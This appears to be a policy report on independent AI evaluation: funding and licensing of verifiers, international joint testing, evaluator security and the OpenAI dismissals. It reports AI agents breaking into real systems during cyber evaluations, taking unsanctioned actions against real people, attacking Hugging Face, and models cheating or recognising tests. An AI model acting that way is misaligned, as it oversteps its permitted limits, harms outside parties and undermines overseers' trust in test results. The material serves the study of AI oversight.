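The Assessment Fund's central rule, like that of the fund Kalkar and colleagues propose, is that the fund selects and pays the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the Assessment Fund and set the requirements for assessors, such as a record of finding faults in models and good internal security. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference.

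The two funds differ mainly in how much power developers keep. A company could leave the Assessment Fund if it disliked the assessors, and the industry body that launched the fund would strongly influence its first rules. Industry and civil society could also contribute to how the non-profit runs it, whereas Kalkar and colleagues exclude companies from governing their own fund and would have a public body approve its budget. But the voluntary fund could start much sooner. It could pay for assessments while legislators worked on a compulsory one, although developers might then cite it as a reason not to legislate.

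### Control of the licensing body

A licensed market may have dozens of verifiers and be able to do without any one of them, but they all depend on the body that licenses them. In the design by Kalkar and colleagues, the body that licenses firms and reviews their work also houses the fund that hires them. Separate governance should keep these jobs apart, but anyone who gained control of both could decide which firms work and which get paid.

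Developers are the most obvious group that might capture the regulator. California requires its agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs the engineers' technical knowledge, and rivals may check one another's self-serving suggestions, but they share an interest in standards that all of them can meet. According to CBS News, late amendments to the Illinois bill on auditors' qualifications and audit content responded to concerns from Anthropic and others. Those others included Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for regulation, so the amendments alone do not show that Anthropic weakened the bill.

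Licensing verifiers also creates a risk of political interference. The Great American AI Act draft would have CAISI issue the licences, and the White House already decides who runs CAISI and what it publishes. An administration could therefore deny a licence to a firm that had embarrassed a favoured company. Control over licensing would let it affect far more evaluations than it could by silencing CAISI alone.

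For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues say it may be wise to shield the licensing body from political shifts, and that it need not be part of the government. They cite ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees using published criteria, expert reviewers and formal appeals. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help whether the body is public or private, because a rejected firm could show that the body had broken its own rules. A private body would still not be fully independent of politics, because it would need a legal mandate to compel developers to pay and cooperate.

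Strict licensing can also produce a very small market. Connecticut's limit of five approved firms may be reasonable for a pilot, but it gives each one a valuable position to protect. High entry requirements could have the same effect without a formal limit, since established firms can most easily afford secure offices and administrative staff. Kalkar and colleagues propose spending part of the fund on training and grants for new entrants, and letting small firms meet simpler quality-control requirements or bid together.

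### What a licence tells the public

People may trust a licensed verifier more than its work deserves. Kalkar and colleagues cite an article in which Scholl warns of a precedent in finance, where before 2008 investors relied on top credit ratings that lenient agencies had given to risky mortgage securities. An AI certificate could similarly mislead people, particularly if they assumed it covered everything a model does.

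California tries to prevent this by requiring the agency to state that its criteria for IVOs are not an endorsement of any AI system, and that registering an auditor is not an endorsement of the auditor. Few people who see "verified" on a product will read these disclaimers on a state agency's website.

SB 813 requires each IVO to send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes to its funding or governance that bear on its independence. The report doesn't have to include what the IVO found, so even an attentive reader might not learn whether a verifier has ever failed a model.

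Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding in a certificate to one version of a system, used for a stated purpose under stated conditions. A new version would need a new review, and a good result for a model used to draft emails would not cover the same model used to screen job applicants. Connecticut similarly requires verifiers to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, its intended use or the setting in which people use it.

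It will be hard to tell for some time whether Connecticut's verified models cause less harm. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins, and must fund the programme from whatever money is available. It also needs developers to volunteer, and those that do may already be the more careful ones, so a good safety record among them would not prove that verification had worked.

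Lawsuits could discourage verifiers from giving false reassurance, but could also deter firms from becoming verifiers. Fathom argues that open-ended liability keeps evaluators out of the field, and Brown wants specialised insurance for them. The Great American AI Act draft goes further by protecting verifiers from any lawsuit that doesn't involve wilful misconduct. People harmed by a model could then not sue a verifier for carelessness, which would leave the licensing body to punish it.

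## A network shared among countries

Whoever controls a licensing body can influence every evaluator that needs its licence. If several governments run their own institutes and share the work, no single government can silence all of them. Sharing the work also lets countries without a frontier developer help decide how to test the models their people use.

Sharing the work also saves money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking test that the UK, Australia and the EU ran partly on software written by CAISI, although the US took no part in that round. Each country can also supply native speakers of its own languages, so the others don't have to pay for translation.

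Local knowledge can also change the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Canada's institute judged answers in Cantonese by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some questions written to test malicious use no longer did so in that setting.

A government may also hesitate to rely on another country's institute, especially if a minister presents the institute's results as a national victory, as Lutnick did with DeepSeek. A government has more reason to trust results its own experts helped produce.

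In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) advised the institutes to concentrate on urgent work that suits their skills and that they can do better together. In particular, they suggested that the institutes agree on standards for companies' risk management frameworks.

### The International Network

The main attempt to share the work is the International Network, which began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Neither China nor India belongs to it, although members have tested models in Mandarin, Hindi and Telugu.

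The network started as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, which should build public trust and so encourage people to adopt AI.

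NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) puts more emphasis on national interests. CAISI takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it will continue to advocate for US interests. Agreement among the ten members therefore doesn't guarantee that a method is neutral, though if one member pushes for a method that suits its own companies, the other nine can object.

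In February 2026 the members published their points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They said evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, report enough detail for others to repeat it, estimate the uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. The members had not settled what evaluators should keep secret or what they should do first when money is short.

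They completed their first guidance document in July, around the time they met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside evaluators that use existing tests and score them automatically. Its main advice is as follows:

- Define the ability you want to measure, then check that the test really measures it.
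- Use separate questions for improving the prompts and for the final score. As a starting point, the document suggests two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the score.
- If an AI model does the marking, have people check a sample of its marks.
- Keep full records, and read them for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

The document leaves out most of the harder work, including tests of safeguards, of agents, of how a model tends to behave, and of how much a model helps someone carry out a task. It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. A new evaluator could use it to compare models for a business, but would need much more to judge a developer's claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

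According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will next work on more guidance, particularly on agents. France's institute has answered one of the questions left open in February. It advises evaluators with little money to identify the decision a test should inform, start with a small test, and go deeper only if the first results justify it.

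### Three joint exercises

The members have published three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Models | What they tested | Who led | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, performance in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking (Mistral Large only) | Singapore and Japan for languages, UK for hacking | Singapore and UK; Japan and Australia repeated the tests in one language each |
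| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for each part | Agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking | Singapore for fraud and data, UK for hacking | Singapore, UK, Australia and EU; France and South Korea ran variations |

In the pilot, three competent teams tested the same model, and their scores on school maths differed by more than five percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams compared their code and records and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software read the answers. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

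The model scored 82.7 out of 100 on reading comprehension when the US team gave it detailed instructions and had it reason step by step, but 73.3 when the UK team gave it basic instructions. Testing by only one institute would not have shown how much the score depended on the tester.

For the February exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts, many designed to draw out harmful answers. Singapore ran them all, and reviewers in each member's institute judged the answers in the languages they knew. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. But on privacy, one model scored about 14% lower in English than in its best other language.

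Another AI model, used as an automated judge, also marked the answers. Its marks differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the tested model had begun with a warning and then helped anyway, and the automated judge had passed the answer. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated judge passed this answer, but the human reviewer failed it.

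The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the hacking tests from the same exercise. The UK used two sets of tasks, one public and one that France had developed for internal use, so at least one member was willing to share an unpublished test.

In July 2025 the institutes tested agents' actions as well as their words. Singapore gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or website containing a malicious instruction, or made it easy to leak private data by accident. Averaged across languages, one model passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. An agent could fail either by acting unsafely or by botching a harmless task, so these figures don't measure safety alone.

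On private data, the smaller model scored eight points better in Farsi than in English, which made it look safer in Farsi. Canada's reviewers found that the agents often started to follow harmful instructions but failed to complete them because they could not use the tools in Farsi. The reviewers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Automated judges did worse at evaluating agents than they had at evaluating conversations. They disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of agent tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

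In the hacking tests, the institutes doubled the token limit for each task from 2.5 million to 5 million and saw almost no additional successes, though more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens. The testers also found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

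The report on this exercise contains an error that the nine participating institutes apparently missed. Its summary contradicts its detailed results on which of the two models did worse when the testers made the output more random.

The institutes were mainly studying methods, and none of their reports describes a test of an unreleased model. The exercises therefore provide little evidence about whether ten countries could jointly evaluate a dangerous new model in the few days developers often allow. Only two of the ten members, CAISI and UK AISI, assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026.

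### Who designs the tests and who runs them

An institute can contribute a lot to a joint evaluation without being able to run one itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what is tested and how, including what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access a test depends on.

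Institutes also differ in how much authority they have over a test's design. One may have some influence over the content by writing questions, while another decides how the results will be interpreted by defining the harms, setting the scoring rules and leading the analysis.

Combining the two kinds of authority gives four configurations.

| Configuration | Does the evaluator control the design? | Does it control the infrastructure? | Example |
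|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained independence | Yes | Yes or partly, but with limited resources | Sunbird AI, Uganda |
| Dependent innovation | Yes | No | AfroBench, a set of tests covering 64 African languages |
| Execution without design | No | Yes | The EU AI Office in July 2025 |
| Extractive collaboration | No or partly | No | Kenya's institute in the joint exercises |

To see how common these are, Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and chose 12 projects. Three researchers each classified every project on their own, then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

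Four projects were classed as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. Only two reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI designed and ran its own study of speech recognition with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. South African universities studied the sentiment of tweets with their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

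The teams that designed their own tests but depended on companies to run them were only partly independent. Masakhane, an African research community, created Uhura, a test in six African languages, and used it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team could publish its results, but either company could have ended the work by withdrawing access.

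Computing power was not always the obstacle. A study run from Barcelona used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and needed only one ordinary graphics card. The African co-authors received credit for collecting images, but the Spanish team designed the study and did the analysis.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, but a company's credits as only partly so. The difference is real, since the company can't withdraw a grant at will, but grants also run out. Sunbird was testing speech models it had trained itself, so its high score shows that it was independent of whoever supplies the computers. It doesn't show independence from a model's developer,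 which is what matters in frontier evaluation.

### What the ten members did

Scarce resources might explain the African results. To test this, Adan and colleagues also recorded what each member of the International Network did in the three joint exercises. Most members are rich, so if money were the whole explanation, most would have both designed and run tests.

| Record across the three exercises | Members |
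|---|---|
| Led and ran models every time | Singapore, UK |
| Led and ran models once | Japan, US |
| Never led, but ran models and added something new to the design | Australia (ran models twice), France and South Korea (once each) |
| Ran models once, but added nothing new to the design | EU |
| Added something new to the design once, with no record of running models | Kenya |
| No record of leading, running models or adding to the design | Canada |

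The institutes that led an exercise also ran models in it. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs. It translated, reviewed and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did for Kiswahili. National income therefore can't fully explain which institutes ran models.

### Kenya's role

Kenya is the network's only African member. In February 2025 its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. They found that the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points. Singapore had written the reviewing guide and the software that calculated the scores.

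By July Kenya was doing more. Its institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools for them. France was the only other member outside the leading group to contribute new tasks. Kenyan staff also helped analyse the hacking tests and are among the report's named authors.

Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring system. The system's automated judges were among the least reliable in Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice their mistakes had little control over the system. Of the four members outside the leading group that helped design the July exercise, Kenya was the only one with no record of running a model. Kenya has a permanent institute with a multi-year mandate, but no public record of dedicated computing power.

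Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models under written terms that last several years. They also propose that participants be free to publish separately and to reuse the tests they helped build. Kenya partly met the first condition, since it wrote tasks but did not set the scoring. It did not have direct access.

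"Extractive" is a harsh word for this arrangement, especially as nobody has shown that Kenya wanted to run the models and was refused. Members may have divided the work according to what each did best. Kenya could also repeat much of the February exercise without asking anyone, because the two models used have downloadable weights and Singapore put the tests on a public platform. It would need computers and staff, but that is a problem of funding rather than authority.

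The complaint is stronger for the July exercise because one of the models testing agents on fraud and private data had closed weights. An evaluator would depend on the company for continued access, and the records show no Kenyan right to rerun the tests.

The study can't settle the question because it relies on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's and leave some roles out. The report on the pilot, for example, does not name the other members that contributed. The twelve African projects are not a representative sample, and two of them are the joint exercises themselves, seen from Kenya's side, so the comparison with the other nine members is not a fully independent test of the theory. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how they agreed their roles, which should help more than another search of the documents.

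### A single international body

A single international body could give every country a vote on the tests, even those that cannot afford their own institute, and could negotiate with developers once on behalf of all its members. A network is quicker to set up, and its institutes can check one another's results, as they did in the pilot. But its members do not have equal access to models. Until October 11, 2026, for example, the Trump administration blocked US companies from giving UK AISI early access to theirs.

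Two days later, around 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems capable of cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would set standards for containing these systems and keep a register of serious security incidents, which should eventually be public. The scientists also want developers to at first keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. They argue that voluntary promises by companies are not enough.

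The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Even if that is true within the EU, the Act does not give other countries a common standard or a shared record of incidents. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who did not sign the letter, thinks the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures and not a threat to humanity's existence. This is a better argument against alarm than against the proposal, since containment standards and incident registers are normal ways to prevent engineering failures. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a body that sets standards still needs someone to inspect the companies.

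Aviation offers one model. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, points to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which governments established in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules. Finlay credits it with contributing to a dramatic fall in accident rates.

One objection is that AI evaluators, unlike aviation inspectors, don't yet have agreed measurements. Finlay largely concedes this, comparing AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. The answer is to develop the measurements first, by strengthening the International Network and linking it to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers established by all 193 UN member states. This would also give countries outside the network a way to influence what it measures. ICAO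 leaves aircraft certification to national authorities, so following its example would mean giving national institutes common rules, not replacing them with one inspectorate.

Finlay also cites CERN, the European nuclear research organisation, as an example of countries sharing scientific equipment. Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds five different concepts behind the phrase and no consistent view of what such an organisation would be for. CERN itself is a research laboratory and does not inspect companies.

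Still, a shared laboratory might suit a country in Kenya's position better than a shared inspectorate. The country's experts could design their own tests and run them on computers that no single member controlled. But they would need developers to provide the models, and a company that hesitates to show an unreleased model to one government may be even less willing to put it in a laboratory shared by ten governments.

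## Is sensitive material safer in few hands?

A developer that shows an unreleased model to ten governments has to trust the security of all ten. Using a single evaluator leaves it only one organisation to trust, but if every other developer uses the same evaluator, a thief who breaks in there can take everyone's secrets at once. Which arrangement is safer depends partly on whether the thief wants one developer's secrets or everyone's.

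### Who gains from a leak and what it costs

Company secrets are most valuable to rival developers, which could save months of research by learning how a leading model works. Release dates and test results would also interest investors and gamblers. METR (2026) warns its staff about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. There may also have been spying. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. A company can't take back a leaked method, but the loss shrinks as other developers work it out for themselves.

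Hazardous knowledge is useful to someone planning an attack, and the public would suffer most of the harm, so an evaluator that considers only its own losses will spend too little on protecting it. Some of the damage can be repaired, because a software company can patch a flaw and a developer can block a jailbreak once they know about it. But nobody can recall a working laboratory protocol from the people who have copied it.

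Leaked test questions would help a developer improve its scores. A leaked test of safeguards is especially bad, because the developer could train a model to refuse those requests but not similar ones. Models may also try to find out how a test works, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator can replace stolen questions, though this takes months for the most elaborate tests. If it doesn't notice the theft, it will keep publishing scores that mean very little.

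Criminals could use an unsafeguarded model immediately, and even a restricted model is an attractive target. According to Tom's Hardware, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used their access to get into Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, and then let in colleagues. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was investigating and had seen no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The contractor was not an evaluation body, but an evaluator's employee could misuse access in the same way. A developer can cancel access once it discovers the misuse, but it can't undo what the intruder has already done, and it can't cut off someone who has stolen the weights.

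### Two near-misses at METR

METR comes closest to being the one evaluator everybody uses. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, in a single exercise. METR had two notable security incidents in the first half of 2026, which it later described publicly (METR, 2026).

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app that controlled them, written largely by AI, had a flaw that turned off the login check without warning. An attacker found the app, got an agent to reveal the key it used to reach public models, and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of computing. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have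 alerted it, and there was no natural limit on spending.

The researcher had no access to unreleased models or company secrets, so the thief didn't get any either. The second incident came closer to exposing them. In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. The hackers probed its public systems and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a route into a database of unpublished results. The database was meant to hold only results from public models, but it also contained some sensitive material. An independent security researcher found the opening and reported it. The hackers had also tried it in passing, but METR found no sign that they got in.

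METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. It has since hired a head of security and plans to add a full-time security engineer. Before the incidents it already had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers how an organisation designs its security controls but not how well they work over time.

Attackers evidently consider evaluators worth attacking. A large evaluation body can more easily pay for a proper security team, which is a good argument for having only a few of them. But an evaluator that worked for one developer would have had much less sensitive material to lose in May.

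### Safeguards and their price

METR vets applicants by checking their backgrounds and references, then gives each new employee one-to-one training that includes mock questioning about secrets. Governments can also require security clearances, but these take time and exclude many foreign experts, in a field already short of people. Vetting also does little to prevent carelessness, which caused both of METR's incidents.

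A secure room on the developer's premises gives stronger protection because the evaluator takes no copy away. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times reported that both had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Working this way makes the evaluator somewhat less independent. The company can see what visitors look at, employees may say less in front of an escort, and colleagues at the evaluator's office can't check the work.

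Controlled computing environments let people work elsewhere but limit what they can do with the material. METR's staff can reach most of its services only from approved devices, and its computers run only approved software. Such controls slow work and add administration, and both are hardest on a small body. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse files that are too sensitive to share directly. The evaluator would then rely on an AI to pick out the important content, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found AI agents often unreliable at reading transcripts.

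Information barriers limit the damage when one person makes a mistake. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's code. Some leaks are harder to prevent. A calendar entry on a meeting-room screen can give away a project, and telling someone that METR does not have access to a certain model helps them guess which model it does have. With barriers, fewer colleagues can also catch an error, and someone who would have recognised the same flaw at two companies may see information from only one.

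A ban on serving two developers at once, which came up in the talks on embedded evaluators, would go further. It would be manageable if it applied only to individuals, though METR would struggle to staff a separate team at each of five companies. If it applied to whole organisations, it would rule out comparisons such as the *Frontier Risk Report*.

Evaluators can also publish part of what they know. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. Withholding material keeps hazardous information from attackers and test questions out of training data, but it also prevents most other evaluators from repeating the test. An institute can share the withheld questions with a trusted partner, as France did with its hacking tasks, but they could then be stolen from either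 one.

### Dividing material or copying it

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of evaluators is the wrong measure of risk. Suppose five developers each have secrets worth one unit, and a breach exposes everything an evaluation body holds. A single body holding all five developers' secrets is a tempting target, with a 5% chance of a breach each year. With five bodies, each has a 2% chance, and a breach at one doesn't make a breach at another more likely.

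| Arrangement (invented figures) | Yearly breach risk for each body | Loss from one breach | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body holds all five developers' secrets | 5% | 5 units | 0.25 units |
| Five bodies each hold one developer's secrets | 2% | 1 unit | 0.10 units |
| Five bodies each hold everything | 2% | 5 units | About 0.48 units |

The first result is 0.05 × 5. The second is 0.02 × 1, multiplied by five bodies. In the third, the chance that at least one body has a breach is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.6%, and any breach exposes all five units. The calculation counts each unit as lost only once, however many bodies leak it.

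Spreading the work among five bodies therefore cuts the expected loss by more than half if they divide the material, but nearly doubles it if they copy it. A single body would have a lower expected loss than five that divide the material if its yearly risk were below 2%, and a lower one than five that copy it if its risk were below about 9.6%. At a yearly risk of 1%, its expected loss would be 0.05 units, half that of five bodies that divide the material.

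For hazardous knowledge, the same calculation can favour a single body, even though it is a bigger target. If any one of the five packages would be enough to cause a catastrophe, losing a second adds little harm, so the risk depends mainly on the chance of any leak at all. That chance is 5% with one body and 9.6% with five, even if the five divide the material. Company secrets are better suited to division, because each leak mostly hurts the developer it came from.

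Real arrangements are mixed, but those for model access look more like copying. METR, CAISI and UK AISI have all worked with several of the same developers. But no evaluator holds everything, and Anthropic's three tiers give new partners less than established ones. An evaluator that reads files on the developer's own machines adds hardly any risk of this kind, since the developer already has to protect the originals. So it makes sense to limit how many places store the material before limiting how many people can examine it.

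### Tests that reached real systems

An evaluator can also lose control of the model it is testing, even if it keeps every secret safe. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

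The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July. It had begun checking old tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to the break-ins. The two organisations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

On August 4, UK AISI disclosed a case of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times on several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

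The Irregular connection was an accident, whereas UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI acknowledges that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved.

Each additional body that runs unsafeguarded models adds a place where containment can fail, which favours having few. But UK AISI's incident happened even though it is among the largest and best-funded evaluators. Its security team helped end the incident by noticing unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. Anthropic and Irregular took months to notice theirs. Still, UK AISI was relying on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

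The institute is now building monitoring of that kind and will give agents internet access only when there is a specific reason to. Anthropic wants evaluation companies' systems to meet the same security standards as any others that run its models. These precautions would help a small evaluator as much as a large one, but they cost money.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company plans an independent review with METR. UK AISI, the British government's institute, also intends to use METR, which has already investigated the Hugging Face attack. If both reviews go ahead, one small non-profit will hold confidential details of serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI.

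### The OpenAI dismissals

Rules that protect company secrets can also discourage employees from telling an evaluator about a danger. This became a public concern after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on October 1. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On September 1 the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation. They asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages on Signal,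 an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. OpenAI fired the employees a week later.

The researchers dispute OpenAI's reasons for firing them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected orally to how he had communicated with METR but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni said he had shared a safety proposal with Greenblatt only after removing company secrets and getting permission to talk to him about it. OpenAI told Wang she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. Wang said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, had opened a sensitive message by mistake and had reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the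 story.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company cited a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter they published" and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

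Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, saying that employment matters are private, and METR declined to comment. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its designs, or it will stop giving evaluators access to those designs. But a dismissal can frighten other employees even if the company had good reasons, because they don't know what the reasons were. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to third parties. Wang worried that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Balesni and Wang both have an interest in the dispute, and neither statement shows how widespread the fear is.

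The three also wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking, among other things, for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, considers such rules a key early test of the company's good faith. The rules would protect both sides. Anthropic has told its employees which subjects they may not discuss with METR, so they have less reason to fear discussing the rest.

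METR is one of the four assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements on November 16, although Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with it. However, thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

### Checking an evaluator's judgement

Employees at least know what is going on inside the company. The public has to rely on the evaluator, and secrecy makes the evaluator hard to check.

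Brundage and colleagues think this is unavoidable. They argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that most people would need an expert to interpret them anyway. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, to potential buyers, and to testers who try to break into their systems. Anthropic similarly argues that evaluators should see what it can't publish and then report their reasoned conclusions.

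Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that auditors do not yet have much of a science to apply. An accountant can check private records and report whether they meet published standards. But nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements whose basis is hidden.

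METR's November study supports this objection. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they can't see it. A second opinion would be most useful for ambiguous evidence like this.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a small but important difference in wording between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement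 was firmer than the company's own analysis justified.

The best remedy is probably to let a second evaluator see the same evidence. Giving that evaluator its own copy would raise the risk of theft, as in the third row of the calculation. Letting it read the files on the developer's machines would add a reader without creating another copy to protect. Brundage and colleagues also propose sending unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A board could check whether managers had hidden something from the public, but it has less reason than a rival evaluator to look for mistakes in a favourable report.

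### The missing records

Nobody has published enough data to replace the invented breach risks with real ones. Evaluation bodies would need to report breaches and near-misses in a common format, along with how many developers' material they held and what they spent on security. Researchers could then check whether bodies with more clients suffer more attacks, and whether their larger security budgets make up for it. Reporting would have to be compulsory or nearly so, because METR's candour currently makes it look less secure than an evaluator that has said nothing.

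Even if every evaluation body reported all its breaches, there might be only a few serious ones a year, because there are only a few dozen such bodies. Staged attacks would give quicker answers. A security firm could put equal effort into breaking into evaluators of different sizes, and record how far it got and how long each took to notice.

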